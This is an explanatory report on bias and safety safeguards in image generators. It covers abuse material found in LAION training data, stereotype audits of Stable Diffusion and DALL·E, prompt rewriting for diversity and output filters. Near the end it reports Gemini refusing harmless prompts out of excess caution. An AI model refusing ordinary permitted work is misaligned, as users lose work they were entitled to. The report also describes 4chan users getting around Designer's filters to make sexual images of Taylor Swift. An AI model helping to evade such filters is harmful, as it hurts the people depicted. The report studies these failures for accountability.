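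Version 2.0 produced fewer such pictures than version 1.4 did without steering, but more than version 1.4 did with strong steering. Strong steering had reduced the average to 9.25% and Japan's share to 12%. Version 2.0 did worse than this possibly because Stability had filtered the images used to train the picture-making network but not those used to train the text encoder. Combining filtered data with steering worked better than either alone.

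The researchers advised against removing all inappropriate images from training data, because a model has to recognize unwanted content to steer away from it. That makes sense if the person running the model wants to avoid such content, but it is less convincing for an open-weight model, since a user who wants to produce such content can leave the steering off.

Filtering the training data made version 2.0 harder to misuse, but it did not fully solve the problem either. Mostaque pointed out that users could train the new version further on sexual images. People could also keep using version 1.4, which Stability could not remove from their computers.

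Stability AI still releases open models. Its *Stable Safety* lists among the company's safeguards a licence that prohibits unlawful or exploitative use of its most capable models. The licence gives the company grounds to act against someone it can identify, but it does not limit what images the models can generate.

### What was in the training data

Researchers had warned about LAION's data before Stable Diffusion existed. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2021) examined LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, and found pornography, racist slurs and depictions of rape. LAION responded by labelling potentially inappropriate images in LAION-5B, but Stable Diffusion's developers decided not to act on those labels.

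Birhane and other colleagues later compared LAION-400M with the newer and larger LAION-5B in *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023). They ran an automatic detector of hateful language on the captions of 3.2 million images from LAION-400M and 12 million from the English part of LAION-5B. Hateful text was more common in LAION-5B, as Girrbach and colleagues note in describing the work. This counts against the hope that harmful material becomes diluted as a dataset grows, but the finding covers only captions because the detector did not examine the images.

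In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported finding 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Outside organizations had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took its datasets offline.

The suspected entries were fewer than one in a million. Thiel thought they probably influenced the models' output, and he was particularly concerned about repeated pictures of the same victims. He did not argue that the entries explained the models' ability to produce abuse images, which could come from combining other material. The images' presence was itself a harm to the children in them.

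In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset. It removed 2,236 links after comparing its data with lists from Stanford, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds abuse material online and works to have it taken down. The new version protects developers who train on it, but it does not change models already trained on the old one, including the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

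### AI-made abuse images in 2025 and 2026

The Internet Watch Foundation publishes the most detailed public counts of AI-made child sexual abuse material. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos as criminal, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026).

All of that increase came from video. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that the foundation found 3,443 videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Subtracting the videos from its totals shows that still images fell by roughly a third, from about 7,000 to 4,600.

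The number of still images then rose sharply. The foundation assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Even compared with 2024, the monthly rate had risen by about 80%.

These figures measure how much material the foundation found, not how much people made. The foundation says its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. They also miss material that people keep on their own devices or share through encrypted channels. The rise is probably real, given its size and the improvement in the technology, but the percentages are a poor measure of how fast production is growing.

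The Internet Watch Foundation believes that open-weight models, which it calls open-source, are mainly responsible. In *Harm without limits* (2026), it calls them "the tool of choice" for offenders and reports that the offender communities it monitors distrust company-run services. It also suggests that the release of several open video models in 2025 may have contributed to the increase in videos.

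This testimony comes from analysts who see the material and the discussions around it, but the foundation has not published a count by model. Some files contain information about the software that made them, but people can remove it. Other images come from apps and chatbot sites, where the underlying model may be unknown. The evidence supports the claim that offenders prefer open-weight models, but it does not show what share of the images those models produced or how many came from Stable Diffusion.

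Britain has also made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce abuse material, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). Under such a law, prosecutors can charge a model's supplier without first having to trace a particular image back to the model.

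## 2022 to 2023: The first outside audits of stereotypes

OpenAI's claim that DALL·E 2's users were "12x more likely" to see people of diverse backgrounds was based on users' opinions. From November 2022, researchers and journalists outside the company published audits that examined the pictures themselves. Four of these audits shaped the later debate. They tested early versions of Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, which the developers have since replaced. Audits such as *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) cover more recent models.

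### How the audits classified people

Each audit had its own way of sorting the pictures.

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make 100 pictures for each prompt. They asked for "a photo of the face of" ten kinds of person, such as "an attractive person" or "a terrorist", and of people in ten occupations. They classified the occupation pictures with CLIP, whose text encoder is part of Stable Diffusion. They gave CLIP photographs of real people who had stated their own race and gender, averaged its numerical descriptions of the photographs in each group, and assigned each generated picture to the group with the closest average. The only racial groups were white, Black and Asian, so they had to assign faces that looked Latino or Middle Eastern to one of those.

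For Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), reporters labelled by eye the gender of the person in each of 5,100 Stable Diffusion pictures, 300 for each of 14 jobs and three words related to crime. Software calculated each face's average skin colour and placed it on a six-step scale that dermatologists use.

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) audited three systems without labelling the gender or ethnicity of the people in individual pictures. The researchers first asked Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2 for people described by 68 combinations of gender and ethnicity terms. A program sorted the resulting 2,040 pictures into 24 clusters by visual similarity. The researchers then asked for a "photo portrait" of people in 146 professions and recorded which cluster each picture most resembled. A picture of an accountant might match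 a cluster made mostly from prompts for white men, without anyone labelling the accountant as a white man. They made 210 pictures of laboratory technicians with each system. If they made as many for every profession, the audit covered about 92,000 pictures of workers.

For *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts, which named different genders, six continents and 27 countries. They then used CLIP to score how similar two sets of pictures were.

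### Who appears

Ghosh and Caliskan's most basic prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person". The resulting pictures were most similar to those for a person from the USA (similarity score 0.77) or Australia (0.74) and least similar to those for a person from Ethiopia (0.34) or Papua New Guinea (0.31). The researchers also inspected the pictures by eye and saw light-skinned faces.

Their evidence that the default person is a man is weaker. The pictures of a "person" had a similarity score of 0.64 with pictures of men and 0.59 with pictures of women. A gap of 0.05 could come from a set that shows mostly men or from a fairly even mixture. The researchers did not count the men and women in the pictures because they did not want to assign gender from appearance.

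The audits of occupations give clearer results. Bloomberg found almost three men for every woman across its images. Women made up about 3% of the judges Stable Diffusion generated, but 34% of judges in the United States. In Bianchi and colleagues' audit, CLIP classified all the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as women. It classified 99% of the generated software developers as white, although only 56% of American software developers are.

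The skews also followed pay and prestige. Cooks in the United States are more likely to be white than chefs are, but Stable Diffusion generated mostly non-white cooks and mostly white chefs. Bloomberg found darker skin in 70% of the pictures of fast-food workers, while 70% of US fast-food workers are white. More than 80% of the pictures of CEOs and lawyers showed lighter skin, close to the white share of those professions. Bloomberg acknowledged that skin tone and race are different, so these comparisons are approximate, but that can't easily explain a gap as large as the one for fast-food workers.

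Words related to crime produced similar results. More than 80% of Bloomberg's pictures of an "inmate" showed people with darker skin, though people of colour make up less than half of the American prison population. Bianchi and colleagues' prompt for "a thug" produced dark-skinned men, and "a terrorist" produced brown-skinned men with beards. The training data are a likely source, since Girrbach and colleagues later found that LAION-400M linked people who looked Black or Middle Eastern with crime-related content more often than expected from their numbers.

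Stability AI told Bloomberg that all AI models have biases from their training data. It planned to train open models on data from particular countries and cultures, but had not started.

### What surrounds them

Counting men and women, or skin tones, would miss some stereotypes, such as those in the scene around a person. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for an American man with his car, it generated a shiny new car. For an Ethiopian or Iraqi man, the car was broken or dilapidated. The prompt "an Ethiopian man" often produced someone who looked malnourished, and "an Iraqi man" could produce pictures of war.

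The researchers showed two random pictures for each of these prompts and did not report how often the stereotype appeared. This was partly deliberate, since they argued that striking examples do more than statistics to make people recognize a harm and act on it. That may be true, but without a rate, nobody can use the examples to tell whether a later model is better.

They did measure household objects, generating pictures of each with no location in the prompt and with "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa" added. Among the pictures with no location, 96% of kitchens, 99% of front doors and 100% of backyards looked most like the North American ones. But the comparison included only those three continents, so a typically French or German kitchen would probably have counted as North American too. The result is good evidence that Stable Diffusion's default home resembled one in a wealthy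 country, but weaker evidence that it was specifically American.

### Who is sexualized

Ghosh and Caliskan had not planned to study sexualization, but noticed it when Stable Diffusion's output filter blacked out 17 of their 150 pictures of women from Colombia, Peru and Venezuela. The filter replaces pictures it classifies as unsafe with black squares. They then ran all the pictures through a separate detector that scores how "sexy" a picture is, meaning sexually explicit but not pornographic.

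| Prompt | Average "sexy" score |
|---|---|
| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 |
| Woman from Peru | 0.63 |
| Woman from Mexico | 0.62 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 |
| Woman from Egypt | 0.28 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 |
| Woman from Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| Woman from Japan | 0.13 |
| Man | 0.04 |

The scores for women from Latin America would probably have been even higher without the black squares. The researchers also saw for themselves that pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American women emphasized breasts and hips.

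Ghosh and Caliskan describe this as the sexualization of women of colour, and name Indian and Egyptian women among those affected. Their scores support a narrower conclusion, since women from India scored only slightly above women from the USA, women from Egypt scored below them, and women from Ethiopia and Japan had some of the lowest scores. For several countries, the average scores for "sexy" and "neutral" add up to more than 1, which should not happen if they are probabilities of separate categories. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact values.

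The low score for Japan contrasts with Schramowski and colleagues' finding that more than 75% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of a "Japanese body" showed explicit nudity. This could be because Ghosh and Caliskan tested a later version, after Stability AI had begun filtering sexual images from the training data, or because they asked for a front-facing photo rather than a body.

Existing safeguards reduced the problem but did not remove it. The output filter blocked some of the most explicit pictures, but most of those it let through for Venezuela and Colombia were still sexualized. Ghosh and Caliskan also informally tried Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers pictures away from unwanted concepts. Prompts that had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 then scored between 0.4 and 0.5, still above the score for women from the USA.

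### Requests that contradict the stereotype

Bianchi and colleagues found that users often could not avoid stereotypes by explicitly asking for something else. Most of Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a white poor person" still showed people with darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes. When the researchers asked for an African man and his mansion, the model drew a simple or broken-down house. When they asked for "a wealthy African man and his house", it drew the man in a suit, but the house was no better. Google Image Search returned photographs of African men in front of mansions, so such pictures were available on the web.

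Adding "from diverse cultures" to the prompt produced more varied pictures of software developers and flight attendants, but a "terrorist" still looked Middle Eastern. The researchers suggested that the model treated "diverse" as meaning different from white Americans.

Some of these failures might come from a general difficulty in combining details rather than a stereotype. A test with DALL·E 2 helps to separate these explanations. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the woman appeared to be listening to someone else. When they changed "disabled" to "blonde", she led the meeting. DALL·E 2 could therefore draw a woman leading a meeting, and the failure depended on how the prompt described her. The researchers published examples rather than a success rate, so the test does not show how often this happened.

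### Did DALL·E 2's guardrails work?

Bianchi and colleagues tested DALL·E 2 after OpenAI introduced its diversity technique. For prompts that named an occupation, they saw a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features. They credited OpenAI's guardrails and suggested that the company had concentrated on occupations because computer scientists had studied occupational bias most.

Other stereotypes remained. An African man stood next to a more worn-down house than an American man did, and every published example of "a happy family" showed a man and a woman with children. The researchers later wrote in a policy brief, *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), that DALL·E "performed similarly to Stable Diffusion". That assessment is harsher than their paper because it leaves out the improvement for occupations.

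Luccioni and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about occupations. They divided the 146 professions into five groups by the share of American workers in each who were women, then calculated how many pictures fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

| Professions | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
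| Second group | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle group | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth group | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Of the three systems, DALL·E 2 had the lowest share of women in every group. It also drew few Black people in any profession. In the professions with the most Black workers, where they make up 22.1% of the workforce, only 4.5% of its pictures fell into clusters associated with Black people.

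A cluster associated with women can contain some pictures of men, and other clusters can contain women. As a check, Luccioni and colleagues had software caption every picture and counted the words for men and women. By this count, women made up 38% of the people in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2. Averaging the columns in the table gives 39%, 34% and 18%. Because the results agree closely, mistakes in either method are unlikely to have produced the ranking of the three systems.

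OpenAI had used "CEO" as an example of a prompt its technique would diversify, but in Luccioni and colleagues' audit, more than 97% of DALL·E 2's images of CEOs fell into a cluster made mainly from prompts for white men.

The two teams may have disagreed because they tested different systems. Luccioni and colleagues sent their prompts through OpenAI's interface for software developers. They could not tell whether OpenAI rewrote the prompts there or changed the model from day to day. Bianchi and colleagues describe their examples as coming from the "first page of results", which suggests that they used the website. If OpenAI applied the technique only on the website, both teams could be right. Luccioni and colleagues have much stronger evidence about the pictures they collected, but those pictures may not represent what most users saw.

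The audit also found that Stable Diffusion 2 generated fewer images of women than version 1.4. Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of version 2's training data. OpenAI had found that a similar filter removed more images of women than of men, so Stability AI's filter may have done the same. But Stability AI had also changed the text encoder, and the audit cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

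### Do the models amplify bias?

Bianchi and colleagues and Bloomberg both concluded that Stable Diffusion portrayed existing inequalities as worse than they are. In *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) found that images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 were also more skewed than both labour statistics and Google's image results. These comparisons cannot show whether the models exaggerated what they had learned or copied training data that were already skewed.

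Seshadri and colleagues investigated this by comparing Stable Diffusion's pictures with its training images. They chose 62 occupations, ranging from mostly male ones such as CEO to mostly female ones such as dietitian. For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts ("a photo of the face of", "a portrait photo of", and a photo of the person "smiling" or "at work"), making 124,000 pictures from version 1.4. They compared these with 500 training images per occupation, chosen at random from those whose captions mentioned the occupation. They used CLIP to label the gender of people in both sets. In a sample of 200 images, its labels matched those of the majority of seven human labellers 98% of the time.

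At first, the generated pictures looked much more skewed than the training images, but the researchers argued that differences in wording between the prompts and the training captions explained much of the gap. The prompts didn't indicate gender, while 59.5% of the captions did, either directly or through a name or pronoun. The captions also used some words differently. Many captions containing "president" referred to the head of a company or association, while the model usually drew something like a president of the United States.

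They therefore repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts. The table shows how much further the generated images were from an even split than the training images were, in percentage points.

| Training captions used | All four prompts | "A photo of the face of" | "A portrait photo of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
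| Only those that do not state gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Those worded most like the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

About two-thirds of the average gap disappeared. In the reverse test, which used the original training captions as prompts, the gap fell to 0.68 points. That test was easier for the model because many captions specified a gender. For captions that did not, the gap was 2.05 points.

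The objection explains most of the gap, but some amplification remained. The remaining gap was small enough to be chance for the prompts with "face" and "smiling", but not for those with "portrait photo" and "at work". The researchers could not trace the cause, partly because OpenAI has not published the data it used to train CLIP, which supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

Their averages also leave out occupations that switched from mostly women to mostly men, or vice versa, because a switch did not fit their definition of amplification. Some of these switches were large. For example, women made up 65% of the supervisors in the training images but between 5% and 18% in the generated pictures, depending on the prompt. The average of 4.35 points therefore understates how far the model could depart from its training data.

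Amplification could occur without lowering the overall share of women. With the "face" prompt, women averaged about 45% of the pictures across the 62 occupations, the same as in the training images, but individual occupations became more extreme. The share of women rose from 89% of nurses in the training images to 100% in the generated pictures, and fell from 23% of programmers to almost none.

Small changes in a prompt's wording could matter more than any of this. Women made up 9% of the attorneys generated from "a portrait photo of an attorney" and 65% of those generated from "a photo of an attorney at work". Across all 62 occupations, images from the "portrait" prompt averaged 29% women. This is a problem for audits that rely on one wording. Luccioni and colleagues asked for a "photo portrait", which may have lowered the share of women they found. The wording is less likely to explain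 why DALL·E 2 did worse than Stable Diffusion, since both received the same prompts.

Later researchers have run into the same difficulty. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) studied the gender of lawyers in Stable Diffusion's images but did not estimate a starting level of bias in the training data, because captions and prompts differ too much. It measured only how the bias changed with the generation settings.

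None of this undermines Bloomberg's finding that Stable Diffusion drew a far smaller share of judges as women than the actual share in the United States. But that comparison has a different weakness, because the result can depend on the country and the profession. *BAFIS* (2026), which tested newer models, found no increase in gender bias compared with German labour statistics. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), the models exaggerated the share of men in stereotypically male professions but roughly matched the real share of women in stereotypically female ones.

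If a model mostly copies the training images whose captions resemble users' prompts, a developer who balances the whole collection may do little to reduce stereotypes. Seshadri and colleagues suggested considering how people write prompts when choosing training data, or rewriting the captions to resemble those prompts.

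## 2023 to 2024: DALL·E 3, Microsoft Designer and Google Gemini

Seshadri and colleagues suggested rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people type. OpenAI did the reverse with DALL·E 3, which it added to ChatGPT in October 2023. It made the training captions much longer than a typical prompt, then had a language model expand users' prompts to resemble the captions.

OpenAI wanted DALL·E 3 to make better pictures, but captions on the web are often useless for training. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, give the example of a bathtub captioned "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". OpenAI therefore trained a model to describe pictures in detail, and its descriptions made up 95% of DALL·E 3's training captions. On one set of short prompts, an automatic judge rated 70% of DALL·E 3's pictures correct, compared with 49% of DALL·E 2's, although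 OpenAI had made other improvements too. A model trained on long descriptions tends to do worse with short prompts, so OpenAI had GPT-4 expand requests like "a bird scaring a scarecrow" into full paragraphs.

ChatGPT was already rewriting requests to improve image quality, and OpenAI used the same step to make the people in the pictures more varied.

### Instructions to vary the people

In an early trial of DALL·E 3, the people in users' pictures were mostly white, young and female. Luccioni and colleagues had found few women in DALL·E 2's pictures, but they had asked only for pictures of workers, while the trial users asked for whatever they liked. OpenAI responded to the trial by changing ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe more varied people when users didn't say what the people should look like.

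Conitzer and Leben, writing on an Oxford University site about AI ethics, published the wording of ChatGPT's instructions in use in December 2023. ChatGPT had to state each person's descent and gender, and it could not make everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. It also had to use all descents, such as Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White, "with EQUAL probability".

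This target differed from the one OpenAI had described for DALL·E 2, which added race and gender with weights based on the world's population. The list of six examples was also careless, since it included white people twice and omitted East Asians. A system that chose evenly from the list would make a third of the people white.

Conitzer and Leben use 100 imagined pictures of American doctors to show how much the choice of demographic target matters. If the five racial groups in the US census were equally likely to appear, 20 of the doctors would be Black. Matching the population would make it 14, and matching the profession would make it six. With no correction, the number might be lower still. They think matching the population and matching the profession are the best candidates, though they accept that someone could defend equal probability as compensation for past unfairness.

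OpenAI tested how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines. It compared the original instructions with the revised ones and also tried having a second language model rewrite the prompt again.

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Revised | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

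OpenAI launched with the revised instructions and no second rewrite, because another step would have made the system slower and more complicated. That raised the score by 3.2 points, about a fifth of the 16.3 points that the best combination would have added. The scores are for prompts, not pictures, so they do not show how varied the people in the pictures became. (OpenAI published counts for DALL·E 3 later.)

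Even small additions to a prompt could change more of the image than intended. When OpenAI added the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park, both the man and the background changed. The rewritten prompt for a scene of "tiny potato kings" included a Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens.

By January 2024, OpenAI had removed the instruction to vary descent and gender. Conitzer and Leben did not know why, but they reported "obvious effects" on pictures of basketball players and scientists.

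### The Brookings tests

Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024 for *Rendering misrepresentation*, a commentary published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They could read the expanded prompts that ChatGPT sent to DALL·E 3, so they could see whether those prompts included a request for variety.

ChatGPT expanded the prompt "a group of rich people" to describe "a diverse group" in front of a mansion. Slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone, and few of the people looked Asian. ChatGPT did not mention diversity when it expanded the prompt "rich people", and the ten published pictures showed little of it. The words "a group of" seemed to prompt ChatGPT to add diversity.

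The December instructions had required ChatGPT to name each person's descent instead of using the word "diverse". The word appears in the new prompts, which fits Conitzer and Leben's report that OpenAI had dropped those instructions. Its use may also help explain the weak results, because "a diverse group" doesn't specify whom DALL·E 3 should depict.

Baum and Villasenor then asked 20 times for "a successful person". All 20 pictures showed a young white man in Western business clothes. None of the expanded prompts gave a gender, ethnicity or age, so those details must have come from the image model. But ChatGPT had added a stereotype of its own to the prompts, typically describing a person with a tailored suit and a luxury watch in a sleek office overlooking a city.

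Twenty pictures are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the model drew someone other than a young white man one time in ten, it would still produce twenty young white men in a row about one time in eight. But the result is strong evidence of a skew, and it shows that the earlier correction had changed the model little. Under the December instructions, ChatGPT should have specified a gender and descent in each of these prompts.

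### Sexual images that nobody requested

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI also loosened its broad training-data filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the categories it considered most important, such as graphic sexual images and hateful images. It did so partly because the earlier filtering had removed images of women more often than images of men.

Loosening the filter gave the model more training images and, OpenAI reasoned, would reduce the bias against generating women. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the old filter, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A model trained on more suggestive pictures is also likely to be better at making them, so OpenAI would have to rely more on its other safeguards.

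Those safeguards also had to handle innocent requests, because early versions of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced a suggestive picture from a prompt such as one about someone "enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park". OpenAI improved its output filter by cleaning up the labels on its training examples, adding examples with small offensive areas, and checking three overlapping parts of each picture. The improved filter caught 93.9% of the sexual pictures in a set from the early trial, up from 73.5%, and 50 of 64 especially difficult pictures, up from one. On a separate test, it wrongly flagged 10.4% of acceptable pictures, down from 22.3%.

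When the filter flagged a picture, the system could send the prompt back to DALL·E 3 instead of refusing. It then used the filter's classifier to steer the new picture away from sexual content as it formed. Safe Latent Diffusion works similarly, but steers with a list of unwanted concepts instead of a classifier.

OpenAI reported that with these measures, the rate of unrequested sexual or borderline images "dropped to 0.7%" on prompts chosen to provoke them. It gave no starting figure, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI's evaluations used classifiers to judge the images. If this one used the same classifier as the output filter, it would have missed any sexual images that the filter missed, and the true rate could be higher.

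OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 requests for pictures of public figures. In the early version of DALL·E 3, 2.5% of the resulting pictures showed a public figure, and in the launch version none did. OpenAI then tried 500 prompts from the trial that seemed likely to produce public figures, often without asking for them directly. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these, and the image system blocked another 29.0% that ChatGPT had let through. About 0.7% still resulted in a picture of a public figure.

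A low failure rate gives less protection against people who keep trying. If each attempt had a 0.7% chance of success, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

### Prohibited images from Microsoft's tools

Microsoft built image tools, including Microsoft Designer and Copilot Designer, on DALL·E 3 and used different safeguards from those in ChatGPT. In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one received more than 45 million views. The research company Graphika traced the images to users of the forum 4chan who were competing to get around the filters on services including Designer and DALL·E, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*.

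404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* also linked the images to a Telegram channel where people used Designer to make such pictures of celebrities. Neither report established which tool made each image. Microsoft replied that its rules prohibited "adult or non-consensual intimate content" and that it was investigating. It also added more protections to Designer.

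Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on the image tools, had reported a way around DALL·E 3's safeguards to the company on December 1, 2023. By Jones's account in GeekWire, Microsoft's internal security team closed the case the same day and suggested telling OpenAI. Jones did so and received no answer, then published a letter on LinkedIn on December 14 urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL·E 3. Jones deleted the letter after a manager relayed a demand from Microsoft's lawyers.

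On January 30, after the Swift images had spread, Jones wrote to members of Congress and to Washington state's attorney general. Microsoft and OpenAI replied that they had investigated and that Jones's technique did not bypass their safety filters. Microsoft added that Jones should have used its internal reporting channels, and Jones pointed to the December 1 report.

Jones's next complaint did not depend on the technique these replies addressed, or on any other. In March, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes the letter's central example: given only the prompt "car accident", Copilot Designer sometimes added "an inappropriate, sexually objectified image of a woman". Jones also objected that Microsoft marketed the tool as safe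 for children, according to WHDH.

The example closely matches the problem OpenAI said it had reduced to 0.7% in its own tests. Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already handled many of the faults in Copilot Designer. If so, two products using the same model gave users very different protection, and tests of DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT were a poor guide to how Microsoft's version behaved. However, Jones gave only examples, with no count for either product.

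Within days Microsoft blocked several of the prompts that had produced the reported images, including "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. But the tool still produced violent car crashes and Disney characters, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Blocking a phrase is quick, but it can also stop legitimate requests, such as a poster for either side of the abortion debate that uses the side's usual name. Other words could still lead to the same violent pictures.

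### Gemini's impossible people

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon posted pictures that went against stereotypes instead of repeating them, such as Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. Other users got pictures of a female pope. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22.

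Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had wanted requests for football players or someone walking a dog to return a range of people. If a user asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, Gemini was supposed to follow the request.

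Raghavan gave two causes for the failure. Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew but had not allowed for requests that "should clearly not show a range", which explains the images of Black Nazi soldiers. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. This explains at least some of the refusals, which Raghavan said Google had never intended for any group.

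Raghavan's account is plausible, but he did not explain whether "tuning" meant rewriting prompts, training the model further, or both. Google did not publish how often either failure occurred, and the pictures that users shared are not enough to estimate the rates. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and a stricter launch process, according to Michigan Public (2024).

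A few simple tests before launch would probably have exposed the problem, since it affected obvious historical requests. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's image generator, Imagine, drew criticism similar to Google's for racially diverse pictures of America's Founding Fathers. OpenAI later added a test for unhistorical images.

### Should developers rewrite prompts?

Prompt rewriting can produce more varied pictures without collecting new data or retraining the image model. A developer can change one instruction and affect every request the same day, and can correct a mistake just as quickly.

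Some research suggests that Gemini's failure was also avoidable. In *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues tested image models on 60 kinds of person. Some, such as "farmer", could be of any gender or race, while others, such as "pope" or "Maasai person", had a fixed gender or race. A model lost points for *recall* if its farmers were all alike, and for *precision* if it drew a female pope.

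Most models had high precision and low recall, meaning they rarely added variety where it was inappropriate but often left it out where it belonged. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, adding variety inappropriately more often than the others but achieving the best overall score of the unmodified systems.

The researchers then tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One steered pictures towards randomly chosen genders and races, whatever the prompt. In another, a language model worked out which genders and races suited the person described and added them to the prompt. This method scored best on both precision and recall. The test was small, covering sixty kinds of person, and the researchers had to decide which ones had a fixed gender or race, but the result shows that pictures can be made more varied without adding historical errors.

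Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, reached a similar conclusion with 756 groups of participants in historical events. They added a general request for diversity to the prompts, such as "from diverse racial groups", and used an automatic classifier to check which of seven racial groups appeared in the pictures. They counted a racial group as correct if it appeared when it should have, or was absent when it should have been.

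| DALL·E 3 prompt | Correct racial groups |
|---|---|
| No added request | 64.9% |
| One of two requests for diversity | 56.4% to 56.6% |
| The same requests with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% to 69.5% |

The added instructions made the images less accurate, but adding facts as well raised accuracy above its original level. The researchers wrote these instructions themselves, so the figures do not measure the effect of OpenAI's. Accuracy was also low without any added instructions. Classifier errors could explain part of this, as could OpenAI's own prompt rewriting, which its API applied by default.

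One objection to rewriting prompts is that it overrides what the user wrote. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture as closely as they could in at least ten attempts. Some used DALL·E 2, others used DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting their prompts, and the rest used DALL·E 3 with most of the rewriting suppressed. The rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by 58%.

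That is a large loss for people who know exactly what they want, though someone with only a vague idea might welcome the added details. The task also made extra details almost certain to hurt the results, and the experiment did not test instructions about race or gender.

Users have also complained about the demographic additions. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a developer who asked DALL·E 3 in January 2024 for a child named Kate cooking with friends. The rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. The instructions that Conitzer and Leben published list the same groups, which suggests that similar instructions applied outside ChatGPT. The developer wanted to leave ethnicity unspecified, but without the rewriting, the image model's defaults would have determined it.

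A separate objection is that the rewriting is secret, which a developer can fix without giving up rewriting. DALL·E 2's users had to infer the added words from signs in the pictures. With DALL·E 3, Baum and Villasenor could read the expanded prompts, and OpenAI's interface for developers now returns the revised text with the picture. Conitzer and Leben argue that instructions in ordinary language are open to public criticism in a way that other corrections are not. They also acknowledge the opposing view that it might be better to leave the bias visible than to cover it up. However, most people who ask for a picture of a doctor will never read the expanded prompt, so disclosing it makes little difference to them.

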